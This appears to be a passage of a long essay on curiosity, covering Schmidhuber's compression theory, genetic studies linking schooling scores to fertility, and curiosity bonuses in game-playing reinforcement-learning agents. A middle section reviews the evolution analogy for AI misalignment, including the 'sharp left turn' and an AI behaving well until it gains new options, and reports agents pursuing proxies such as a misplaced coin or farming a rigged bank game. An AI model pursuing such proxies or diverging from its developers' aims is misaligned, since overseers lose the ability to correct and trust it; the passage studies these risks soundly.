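The theory explains why people tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and why listeners who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than those who haven't. Like Singh and colleagues, Schmidhuber thinks that a learner with limited abilities does better with built-in curiosity. He assumes that understanding the past better can only help, and explicitly leaves aside cases where curiosity is dangerous.

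But Schmidhuber's compression theory leaves out much of what people want from art. He sets aside songs that people love because they associate them with a first kiss, and treats praise and money as a separate kind of reward. People also return for decades to music they know by heart, even though there should be little left to compress. They may still be finding new details, but that seems unlikely with a song as simple as "Happy Birthday".

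The size of the reward is also a problem for the theory. Someone who noticed that all 10,000 numbers in a telephone directory begin with the same three digits could store them in about 100,000 fewer bits, a far larger saving than any joke could provide. Perhaps the brain never tries to store the directory, but then something other than compression determines what is worth storing, and the theory doesn't explain why so many stories are about love and murder.

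Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2008 that the evidence for his theory was mostly anecdotal. He proposed asking people to rate their pleasure while they learned a pattern, to see whether it peaks when they are improving fastest. Later work on music gives partial support. Vincent Cheung and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to estimate how predictable each chord was in a set of American pop songs. Listeners enjoyed surprising chords when they had been confident of what was coming, and unsurprising ones when they had been unsure. So pleasure in music depends on prediction, but a listener can enjoy a surprising chord without learning anything from it, and in Schmidhuber's theory only learning is rewarding.

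### How much of this is curiosity

The mathematician G. H. Hardy, who was proud that his number theory had no practical use, listed the main motives for research in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He put curiosity first, followed by professional pride and then ambition for reputation, position and money. This is one man's opinion, and how much each motive contributes is hard to measure because the same theorem can satisfy all three.

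Work that nobody was meant to see helps to separate curiosity from the desire for status. Henry Cavendish, a rich and painfully shy English chemist, made major discoveries about electricity in the eighteenth century and left most of them unpublished. Srinivasa Ramanujan lost his college scholarship in India because he neglected every subject but mathematics. Curiosity can evidently keep people working when the work won't raise their status, or may even lower it. But these are exceptional people, and bitter disputes over who discovered something first are just as easy to find. In chess, where the point is to beat someone, rivalry probably matters more.

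The evidence about ordinary pupils is better. Kou Murayama and colleagues (2013) followed about 3,500 German schoolchildren for five years. Intelligence predicted how good they were at mathematics at the start, but not how much they improved. Interest in the subject predicted improvement, as did study habits and a sense of being in control of their results. This is a correlation, and doing well can make a subject more interesting. Still, it is what one would expect if intelligence sets pupils' starting level and interest helps them improve from there.

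Curiosity is not enough by itself. Harlow's monkeys worked at their puzzles for hours without food rewards, but no monkey has invented arithmetic. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, treat human curiosity as an adaptation to a world that never runs out of new things, and give the scientific method as an example. The people they describe also need intelligence, and usually a good deal of teaching, to form hypotheses about causes and build instruments to test them. Ramanujan had plenty of curiosity and talent, but he learned much of his mathematics from a single out-of-date book and, without a university library, spent years rediscovering results that Europeans already knew.

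Assigning percentages of credit to ability, motive and culture makes little sense, because each multiplies the effect of the others, and number theory would not exist without all three. Culture accounts for most of the difference between a forager's arithmetic and a mathematician's, since the two are born with much the same brain. General intelligence, which foraging plausibly required, lets people learn what their culture contains. Curiosity best explains why people take up and persist with subjects that have no apparent use, although the desire for status often motivates them too. The evidence is weakest for play. Boyd may be right that art grew out of it, but nobody has shown that a playful childhood makes a better mathematician or musician.

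## Schooling, family size and whether people have departed from what evolution selected

G. H. Hardy, Henry Cavendish and Srinivasa Ramanujan had no children, but Leonhard Euler, who was at least as devoted to mathematics, had thirteen, so a few famous cases can't show whether a life of the mind lowers fitness. Larger studies test whether people who carry genetic variants associated with more schooling have fewer children.

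They do, slightly, at least in three rich countries in the twentieth century. This result matters to the debate about AI because several writers use modern humans as their main example of minds that no longer do what they were selected to do.

### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect how long people stay in education, each by a tiny amount. To estimate the effects, geneticists take a large group of people whose DNA and schooling they know, and measure how strongly each variant goes with extra schooling. They can then calculate a polygenic score for anyone else whose DNA they have:

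score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the variant's weight, estimated from the first group's results. Researchers then rescale the scores so that their standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals 1. Someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84 per cent of people.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated genetic scores for Icelanders from about 620,000 places in the genome, weighted using data from 278,948 people outside Iceland. The score explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling, and the strongest single variant explained 0.10 per cent. The score is far too weak to predict how long a given child will stay at school, but strong enough to compare averages in a large population.

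The score also reflects upbringing, because parents who carry the same variants may provide a home that helps with schoolwork. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* compared 1,095 children with both of their parents. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with exam results 0.34 standard deviations better at age 16, but only 0.22 better once the researchers adjusted for the parents' scores.

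### How many fewer children

Kong and colleagues matched the scores of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 to a national genealogy. Women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in the score, and men had 0.054 fewer. The women had 2.84 children on average, so 100 women with scores one standard deviation above the average would have about 276 children instead of 284.

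A difference this small can still change a population. A mother passes on half her genes, so women's contribution to the change in the average score over one generation is

(−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 = −0.015 standard deviations.

Kong and colleagues added the men's contribution and accounted for people with high scores having children later and so passing on their genes more slowly. They calculated that the average score would fall by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The measured average fell by about 0.012 per decade among people born since 1940, which is close enough to support the calculation. At 0.010 per decade, the average would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation.

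Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, had already found selection in the same direction among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that it was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation. Actual schooling rose by much more than that over the same period because society changed, so variants that favour schooling can become rarer while people spend longer at school. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) wrote a commentary, *When genes and environment disagree*, to prevent misreadings of his result.

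### Later births and contraception

Most of the difference in Iceland comes from very young parents. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to women of 21 or younger and to men of 22 or younger, people with high scores had as many children as everyone else. They had fewer in their twenties but made up for it after 30.

British data show the same pattern. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 genetic scores for traits including education, body weight and depression, and compared them with the number of children that about 350,000 people had. Scores that predicted more education and higher earnings were generally associated with fewer children. But when the researchers adjusted for women's age at first birth, 18 of the 33 associations changed direction. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, which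 used the same database, found that the genetic variants linked to more schooling overlapped heavily with those linked to a later first birth. The genetic correlation between schooling and age at first birth was 0.81, where 1 would mean complete overlap, while the correlation between schooling and number of children was only −0.35.

So people with high scores have fewer children mainly because they start later, which contraception makes much easier. A woman today can spend her twenties on a doctorate while living with a partner. A woman living with a partner in 1800 would probably have had several children by 30, whatever her interests. Such interests could therefore have had little effect on family size for nearly all of human history.

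### The price of an hour

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation that has nothing to do with curiosity. Looking after a child takes time, and an hour costs more in lost pay to someone who could earn more in it. On the other hand, someone who earns more can better afford a child. In their simplest model, people get satisfaction U from income Y and from the number of children N:

U = u(Y) + aN, where Y = (1 − bN)W

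W is what the person could earn by working full time, b is the share of working time that each child takes, and a is how much the person wants children. If each child takes a tenth of a parent's working time, a parent who could earn £20,000 a year gives up £2,000 per child, and one who could earn £60,000 gives up £6,000. Whether the richer parent has fewer children depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, income makes no difference to how many children they have. If extra money loses its value more slowly, the richer parent has fewer.

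With a suitable choice of u, the model predicts that the link between the scores and family size should be strongest among poorer people, less educated people and single parents. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found this pattern in Britain. In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024), Hugh-Jones and Edwards tested the model on 8,827 white Americans and found that the link was stronger among poorer and unmarried people but not among less educated ones. They also used the respondents' siblings and grandchildren to study the generations before and after. In all three generations, scores that went with more education tended to go with fewer children.

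The difference between men and women is harder to explain if people have fewer children because studying takes up their time. In Iceland, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.045 fewer children for women but almost no difference for men. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that schooling and family size are related in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. A degree takes men as long as it takes women, so if time spent studying were the main reason for having fewer children, educated men should have fewer too. The pattern makes more sense if educated women have fewer children because women do most of the childcare and have fewer years in which to have children.

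### Why schooling is a poor measure of curiosity

Someone can leave school at 16 and spend every weekend identifying moths, while a classmate who finds the law dull studies it for six years because it pays well. The law student counts as more intellectual on a score for schooling, which also reflects patience, health, obedience and whatever else keeps people in classrooms.

Perline Demange and colleagues (2021) estimated that 57 per cent of the genetic variation in schooling is independent of performance on cognitive tests. This part overlaps genetically with openness to experience, a personality trait close to curiosity, but also with risk avoidance. Avoiding risks could reduce births at age 19 even if curiosity had no effect.

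Kong and colleagues found that the score predicts family size even among people with the same schooling. Among women who had only the compulsory minimum, each standard deviation increase in the score still went with 0.079 fewer children. They suggest that the score partly measures a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. That tendency, which again is different from curiosity, probably leads to more consistent use of contraception.

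Hugh-Jones and Edwards included a score for openness among the 68 they tested, but it did not pass their strict statistical threshold. The only five that did were the scores for education, age at first birth, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, self-rated health and ever having smoked. Their sample was small for this kind of work, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of openness. A better test would measure curiosity in childhood and count the children those people had by age 50.

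### When status brought larger families

Before contraception, the people with the most leisure to study often had the most children. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton (2006) studied English wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men who left wills had twice as many children as the poorest. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 33 nonindustrial societies and found that higher-status men had more reproductive success. The average correlation was a modest 0.19 across several kinds of status, including hunting skill, wealth and political influence.

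The most relevant case is imperial China, where a man could gain high office by passing examinations in classical literature. Sijie Hu (2023) studied family genealogies from the Ming and Qing dynasties and found that men with degrees or offices had more than twice as many surviving sons as other men, mainly because they could afford to marry more than once. Rich families could also afford tutors, so wealth rather than study may explain the difference. Still, years of memorising ancient texts did not stop these men from having large families, and may have helped.

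Daniel Nettle and Helen Clegg (2006) surveyed 425 British adults and found that professional artists and poets reported about twice as many sexual partners as people who made neither art nor poetry. *The sexual selection of creativity* cites other studies in which poets and painters of both sexes had more partners than people in other jobs, although the results for music are mixed. It also names famous people whose creativity supposedly brought them lovers and children, but one of them, Vincent van Gogh, never married and had no acknowledged children.

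These studies rely on people's reports of their own sex lives, and artists may be more willing than others to report many partners. With contraception, having more partners also doesn't mean having more children. Nettle and Clegg's result supports the idea that making art can attract partners, which could have raised fitness in the past, but it doesn't support the claim that making art raises fitness now.

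The evidence suggests that traits leading to long education have recently had a small reproductive disadvantage in some rich countries, mostly because people with them have children later, and that high status used to go with having more children. Kong and colleagues expect the direction of selection to change with social conditions, and point out that selection must once have favoured the genetic variants linked to longer education. None of these studies measures how curiosity itself affects family size.

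### The argument from evolution to AI

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, made well-known versions of the argument in 2022. They are Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*. By alignment they mean a match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. The argument runs:

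1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves.
2. Over many generations it produced human minds, which can learn and reason about almost anything.
3. These minds don't aim to spread their genes. They want food, sex, company and knowledge, which in the past tended to lead to descendants.
4. As people became more capable, they found ways to get what they wanted without having the descendants.
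5. Training an AI system is also a process of keeping whatever changes produce a better result by some measure.
6. So training may produce a very capable system that pursues something other than that result.

Soares also expects an AI's abilities to spread quickly to new areas at some point, while its good behaviour fails to spread with them. He calls this the sharp left turn. He argues that good reasoning in one subject tends to help in others, and that bad reasoning in any subject leads to failures that reveal the mistake. A bridge built on wrong sums falls down whatever its builder's purpose, but nothing corrects the purpose itself in the same way.

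Yudkowsky points out that humans broke with reproduction thousands of years after they took up farming, when reliable contraception arrived along with a burst of other technology. By analogy, a system could behave well through most of its development and stop only when it gained new options.

One example is enough to conclude that training "may" have this result, and humans seem to be one. Concluding that it probably will requires knowing how similar training is to evolution, and most of the dispute is about that.

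### Whether fitness was ever a target

Kaj Sotala (2023) objects to treating fitness as something evolution aimed at. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and selection can favour opposite traits at different times. Some bacteria benefit from producing a poison and its antidote when most of their neighbours have no protection. When most neighbours are protected, producing them wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't. A chess program, by contrast, is rewarded for winning throughout its training.

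He also thinks that people's basic drives have hardly changed. A reader of Homer can still follow why the characters fight, grieve and show off. Babylonian mathematicians were solving quadratic equations almost four thousand years ago, and they would probably enjoy seeing what later mathematicians have done. If modern humans had turned away from their original values, ancient people should seem much stranger to us.

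Sotala accepts that the same drives lead to different behaviour when the environment changes, but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows an AI will go catastrophically wrong by default. He adds that developers can train a system towards one explicit goal from the start, which evolution never did with people.

Defenders of the argument can grant that evolution had no target, because they need only show that some drives leave open how to satisfy them. A drive to blink produces blinking, but a drive for knowledge has led people to taste unfamiliar plants, sail across oceans and build particle accelerators. People have always hated disease, yet they could not eradicate smallpox until they understood vaccines and could organise a worldwide campaign. Someone who had watched only their ancestors' behaviour could not have predicted the eradication.

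That answer counts against the claim that unchanged drives mean predictable behaviour. Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily bad, and most people are glad that smallpox has gone. A separate weakness in Sotala's point about explicit goals is that rewarding a system for winning doesn't guarantee that winning becomes its goal. The system may instead learn thousands of habits that usually lead to a win, and those habits could have unpredictable results outside the game.

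### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the sudden rise in human ability had a cause that AI training lacks. For most of our history, brains learned much faster than selection could change genes, but nearly everything a person learned died with them. Cumulative culture, which Joseph Henrich also credits with most of what people can do, let people pass that learning on, and human ability then rose quickly. An AI system already keeps what it learns from one stage of training to the next, so there is no comparable loss for culture to fix.

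Pope's argument is mainly about whether AI abilities will jump, and he accepts that they could jump in other ways, for example if AI systems speed up AI research. A gradual rise in ability could still produce a system that pursues the wrong thing.

Pope also argues, about aims, that someone who grew up among foragers and someone who grew up in modern London are like two separate AI training runs, because they learned from different experiences. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how one trained mind behaves in a new situation. This is a good objection to many versions of the analogy, but not all. For example, a woman who reached adulthood before the contraceptive pill existed and started taking it at 30 had the same upbringing and the same mind before and after.

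There is also direct evidence from AI that training can produce the kind of failure the evolution argument describes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles well, but it pursued something that had only coincided with the reward in training. The problem became much less common when the coin was elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels, so developers can sometimes prevent such failures if they know what to vary.

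Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with the critics that human evolution is not a very good analogy for building AI. Developers write a learning method and often a reward function, which resemble what evolution put in the genome. The training that follows resembles one person's learning more than thousands of generations of selection.

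Byrnes nevertheless thinks the argument makes an important point about what he calls autonomous learning. People developed language, science and industry without lessons from anyone outside humanity. They could judge for themselves which ideas made sense, keep those and build on them. An AI that could do the same might go well beyond its training data and discover options its developers never considered when they shaped its aims.

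This partly answers Pope, because culture passes on discoveries but someone has to make them. How worrying it is depends on how an AI's aims extend to the new options. Byrnes also gives the case for optimism. It is often easier to tell whether people would like an outcome than to bring it about, so a system might understand what people value well before it could do anything dangerous. But a system could understand what people value without caring about it.

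### More than eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023) accepts evolution as a comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. There were probably a few million people before farming, and there are now more than eight billion. Few large animals have ever multiplied so successfully. On this measure, evolution produced very capable minds that kept doing what it selected for, even though few of them ever thought about their genes.

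The size of the human population shows that minds can serve an end for a long time without aiming at it. Hunger, lust and love of children were enough for humans to populate the planet, so it is wrong to describe them as a complete failure by evolution's standard.

Selection favors genes whose carriers leave more descendants than other people do, and growth of the whole population doesn't show which genes those are. A large population also doesn't show that people would keep having children if they could easily avoid it. Most of the growth came from farming, sanitation and medicine, which kept more people alive at a time when they had little control over births. Since then, birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. The United Nations reported in 2024 that more than half of all countries had fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady without immigration.

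Cannell's supporters can reply that this may be temporary. People who strongly want children will leave more descendants than people who don't, so if the wish is partly heritable, selection should strengthen it, which could rescue the population over many generations. The argument is less reassuring about AI, because developers would not want to wait through a long period of bad behaviour for the system to improve.

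The disagreement is partly over what success means. Humans have done extremely well if success means total numbers so far, but not if it means using their abilities to leave as many descendants as possible. Men do not compete to donate to sperm banks, for example. Recent birth rates are more relevant to AI than the total population is, because developers need to know whether a system will continue to do what they want after it becomes able to do otherwise.

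### What curiosity adds to the argument

Most people who use the evolution analogy choose contraception as their example. Couples who use contraception know that sex can lead to pregnancy, and deliberately keep the pleasure while preventing the result. A number theorist following her curiosity, by contrast, finds out what she wanted to know, just as a forager might when following unfamiliar tracks. She isn't blocking a result or tricking her brain with a substitute. Curiosity still works as it always did, but there is now far more to find out, and much of it has no bearing on food, safety or children.

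Curiosity has also helped bring about this change, because people who wanted to know how the body works made the discoveries that led to modern contraception and vaccines. Unlike a taste for sugar, a drive to learn can produce knowledge that changes what every other drive leads to. If an AI system had a comparable drive, developers who checked only whether its drives had changed since training might find nothing wrong, even if those drives now led to different results.

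This supports Sotala's weaker version of the argument more than Soares's sharp left turn. Humans need not have acquired new aims when they became capable, because an old aim produces new results in new conditions. The example also doesn't suggest that the new results must be disastrous. Even if curiosity caused all of the difference that Kong and colleagues measured, which it almost certainly doesn't, it would reduce the average Icelandic woman's family size by about 3 per cent for each standard deviation.

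## Curious game-playing agents and the noisy television

Programmers write a software agent's curiosity bonus as a formula, so they can change it or switch it off to see what difference it makes. Nobody can remove a person's curiosity to run the same test. Researchers have mostly run these experiments with video games. Their curious agents have learned to play without seeing the score, but have also stopped exploring because of a flickering screen.

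### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

The first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, climb one more ladder and take a key. A well-known version of Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table, scored zero after 200 million frames of play.

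Before the first reward, the agent has no successful actions to repeat. It moves more or less at random, and its chance of success shrinks very quickly as the task gets longer. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it takes twenty, they will succeed about once in a trillion.

Montezuma's Revenge is easier than that, because many different sequences of moves lead to the key. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, say that random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million. They add that several agents with no special method of exploring had reliably reached about 2,500 points. The later rewards are harder to reach, because they can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect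 player, and the agent has to survive the whole way between them.

### A reward for failed predictions

A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from in between. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward an agent when it fails to predict the result of its own action. They add this bonus to the reward for the task:

r(intrinsic) = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

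Here sₜ₊₁ is what the agent sees after it acts. A neural network, φ, turns that image into a list of 288 numbers, called features. Another network produces φ̂, a forecast of the same list, from the features of the previous image and the agent's action. The bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, multiplied by η/2, where η is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. If there were only two features, forecast as 3 and 5 but actually 3 and 7, the squared differences would add up to 4 and the bonus would be 2η.

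When the agent keeps returning to the same place, the forecasts improve and the bonus shrinks, so it can earn more by going somewhere new.

The agent could instead predict the image itself, pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues point out that such an agent would keep watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict exactly where each leaf will be, so the prediction error would stay high, even though the leaves make no difference to anything the agent does.

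They therefore wanted features that exclude the leaves. To get them, they trained φ on a different task, inferring the agent's action from the images before and after it. A wall that looks closer is a clue that the agent moved forward. The leaves provide no clue, so recording them doesn't help φ with the task. But φ may also leave out things that matter to the agent, such as an approaching car, because they provide little information about the action it has just taken.

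They tested the bonus in a version of Doom where the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent learned to find it every time, while an agent without the bonus never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, which probably means two out of three, since they ran each method three times. An agent that predicted pixels never succeeded from that distance.

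The researchers then replaced 40 per cent of the image with random static. From 270 steps away, the agent with learned features still found the vest every time, while the agent that forecast pixels did much worse than it had without the static. They also gave agents random numbers as a bonus, and none of those agents reached the vest. The curious agent's success therefore depended on what the bonus measured, not just on having an extra reward.

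### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' bonus is simpler, because it doesn't involve predicting what happens next:

r(intrinsic) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

In this formula, x is the image the agent sees now, and f is a neural network with random settings that never change. The other network, f̂, learns to copy the output of f on images the agent has seen. It copies well on similar images and badly on others, so the error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The output of f is arbitrary and only has to be the same every time for the same image.

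Random network distillation can handle some kinds of randomness because it doesn't try to predict the next image. An agent that does can never reliably predict whether a coin will land heads or tails, but with random network distillation, both sides of the coin soon become familiar.

Burda and colleagues also let the curiosity reward continue after "game over". A player who tries a risky jump to reach a secret room loses little if she has to start again, and the researchers wanted the agent to take similar risks. Agents trained this way explored more rooms. The researchers didn't do the same with the score, because an agent could then collect an early reward, get itself killed and repeat this for ever.

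### What the agents achieved

Without being given a score, Pathak and colleagues' agent got through more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it could already predict. It never got past a pit that takes 15 to 20 key presses in the right order to cross. Because it always died there, it had no sign that the game continued on the other side.

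Burda's group and Pathak's then tested agents driven by curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and reported the results in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. Agents with features like those of Pathak and colleagues scored higher than random play in about 75 per cent of the Atari games. With much more computing power, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

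These results depend partly on the games. Designers keep people playing by putting something new behind each obstacle, so an agent that looks for new things tends to make progress. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, every hit scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, novelty and score were mostly unrelated, and curious agents could do worse than random ones. Natural environments were not designed to reward curiosity, so success in games is weak evidence of how useful curiosity is to an animal.

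Random network distillation did well on Montezuma's Revenge even without the game's score as a reward, finding 21 rooms in one run. With rewards for both curiosity and score, its average score was well above an average human player's. The table gives the results for the study's six games, which all have rare rewards.

| Game | Score only | Score and curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
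| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Curiosity made a large difference in three of the games and almost none in Pitfall! or Solaris. The agents also needed far more practice than people do. Each trained on nearly two billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at the usual 60 frames a second.

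The results on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Gravitar were records in 2018, but later systems have beaten them. *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) describes the Go-Explore system's Atari performance as previously unmatched. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which used random network distillation as part of its curiosity bonus, scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) credits a simpler system, BYOL-Explore, with superhuman results on the games where exploring is hardest.

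### A television in a maze

The noisy television began as a thought experiment, which Burda and colleagues carried out in their large-scale study. They used a simulated maze of nine rooms, in which the agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial, but agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

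The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action, which switched it to a random channel. The agent couldn't predict the next picture however often it changed the channel, so doing so always produced a bonus. Learning slowed drastically, both with features like those of Pathak and colleagues and with features from a random network. Some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently, after much longer training.

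The noisy television is a harder problem than the static in Doom because the agent controls the channel. The agent's actions did not affect the static, so features trained to reveal those actions could leave it out. A sudden change of channel, however, reveals that the agent has just pressed the button, so the same training makes the features record the change.

Curious agents can also get stuck in ordinary games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues compared their agent with one that predicted the next image. On Montezuma's Revenge, the image-predicting agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400. To make the game harder to memorise, the researchers had set it to repeat the previous action at random moments, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't tell whether its next step would take it into the next room.

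Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a trap for curious agents in Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the getaway car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to drive in and out continually while dropping dynamite, which goes off at times the agent can't predict. Its score rose because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it saw less and less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of whether curiosity was working.

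### When a coin pays more than a corridor

An invented example shows when an agent gives up exploring. A screen displays a fair coin flip at every step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way, so the squared error is always 0.25. The agent can also visit a corridor, which it can learn to predict. The error there starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each visit, so after n visits it is 0.9^n. The agent always goes where the next reward is higher.

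| Visits to the corridor so far | Error: corridor | Error: screen | Progress: corridor | Progress: screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0 |

If the reward is the prediction error, the agent visits the corridor 14 times and then watches the screen for all its remaining steps, although 23 per cent of the corridor's original error could still be removed. Adding corridors would only delay this. With ten corridors and 1,000 steps in total, the agent would spend 140 steps exploring and 860 watching coin flips on the screen.

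If the reward is learning progress, the agent earns the fall in error from one visit to the corridor to the next, which is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. It earns nothing from the screen, because the error there never falls. The agent therefore keeps visiting the corridor for a shrinking reward, and any new corridor it finds will give a larger reward than the old one.

### Other ways a curiosity bonus fails

An agent can also lose track of places that it has only begun to explore. Suppose it starts in the hall of a large house, looks into the first few rooms of the east wing, then explores all of the west wing. The east wing still has new rooms at its far end, but the nearest ones are now familiar and give almost no reward, so the agent has little incentive to go back through them. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment. It also describes derailment, in which an agent tries to return to a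 promising place but its random exploratory moves take it off course.

*Go-Explore* (2019) deals with both by keeping an archive of the different situations the agent has reached and how to get back to each one. The agent picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. In a simulator, the agent can return by loading a saved game, but a robot would have to physically travel back.

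Curiosity can also lead an agent into danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it had learned to get in Montezuma's Revenge, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates, and get on and off vanishing bridges. They suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them. The agents in the large-scale study mostly avoided dying, but only because death returned them to the familiar start of the game. If something new had happened after each death, the bonus would have rewarded dying.

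The bonus may also conflict with the task. When a curious agent in the large-scale study played Pong, its rallies got longer while its score stopped improving, since a long rally is less predictable than a quick win. With curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. In Private Eye, adding a small curiosity bonus to the score reduced the agent's average from about 5,000 points to about 3,000, although the bonus helped in the other four games tested. Designers have to choose how much weight to give the bonus, and the right weight may vary by game.

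A bonus can also fail to make an agent plan ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so a player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for reaching the last room was too small to make up for losing those points. Their agent saved the keys only occasionally, by luck.

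### Paying for progress

The oldest repair is almost as old as the problem. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace both to papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. He first proposed rewarding prediction error, and then, in a second paper, rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions. In the simplest version, the agent measures its error on something it has just seen, learns from it, and measures the error on the same thing again:

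r(intrinsic) = error before learning − error after learning

This method should give no reward for a coin flip, but the simple version does, because it tests the agent on the flip it has just learned from. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5, sees heads, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so it receives a reward of nearly 0.05 even though it is no better at predicting the next flip. In the invented example, the corridor would give a smaller reward than this after eight visits.

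Bhaskara and Wang tested several bonuses in a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each square always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white dots, which the agent could learn. In the other half, the squares showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly the agent predicted the patterns in the learnable half. Agents rewarded for prediction error rarely went there and finished with an error of 7.11. Agents rewarded for one-step progress did much better, at 2.94, but agents that wandered at random did better still, at 2.35.

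### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the agent estimate how much of its error is noise and subtract that from the reward. For each pixel, the agent's network forecasts a value and also a variance, which is the squared error it expects to make because of randomness alone:

r(intrinsic) = squared error − η × estimated variance

An accurate variance estimate for the coin is 0.25, and with η set to 1 the reward averages zero. Without a limit on the estimates, the network could classify every error as noise and the bonus would disappear everywhere, so the training rule includes a penalty that rises with the estimated variance.

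In a first test, the network saw a handwritten digit and had to predict the next one. A 0 always led to the same 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary reward for prediction error stayed high for the random digits, but subtracting the variance made the two cases equally rewarding.

The researchers then placed agents in grids of four and six rooms and gave them an action that filled about half of their view with random values. This "television" greatly reduced how much an ordinary curious agent explored but had almost no effect on the new one. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers added a button that replaced the game screen with unrelated pictures. With the button, the new agent did better than random network distillation and the method of Pathak and colleagues, but without it, both older methods did better. In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise made the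 car explore more of the maze and score fewer points.

The estimate of noise is least reliable where the agent has little experience, which is where a curious agent is supposed to explore. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and that the network is not guaranteed to subtract only the random part of the error.

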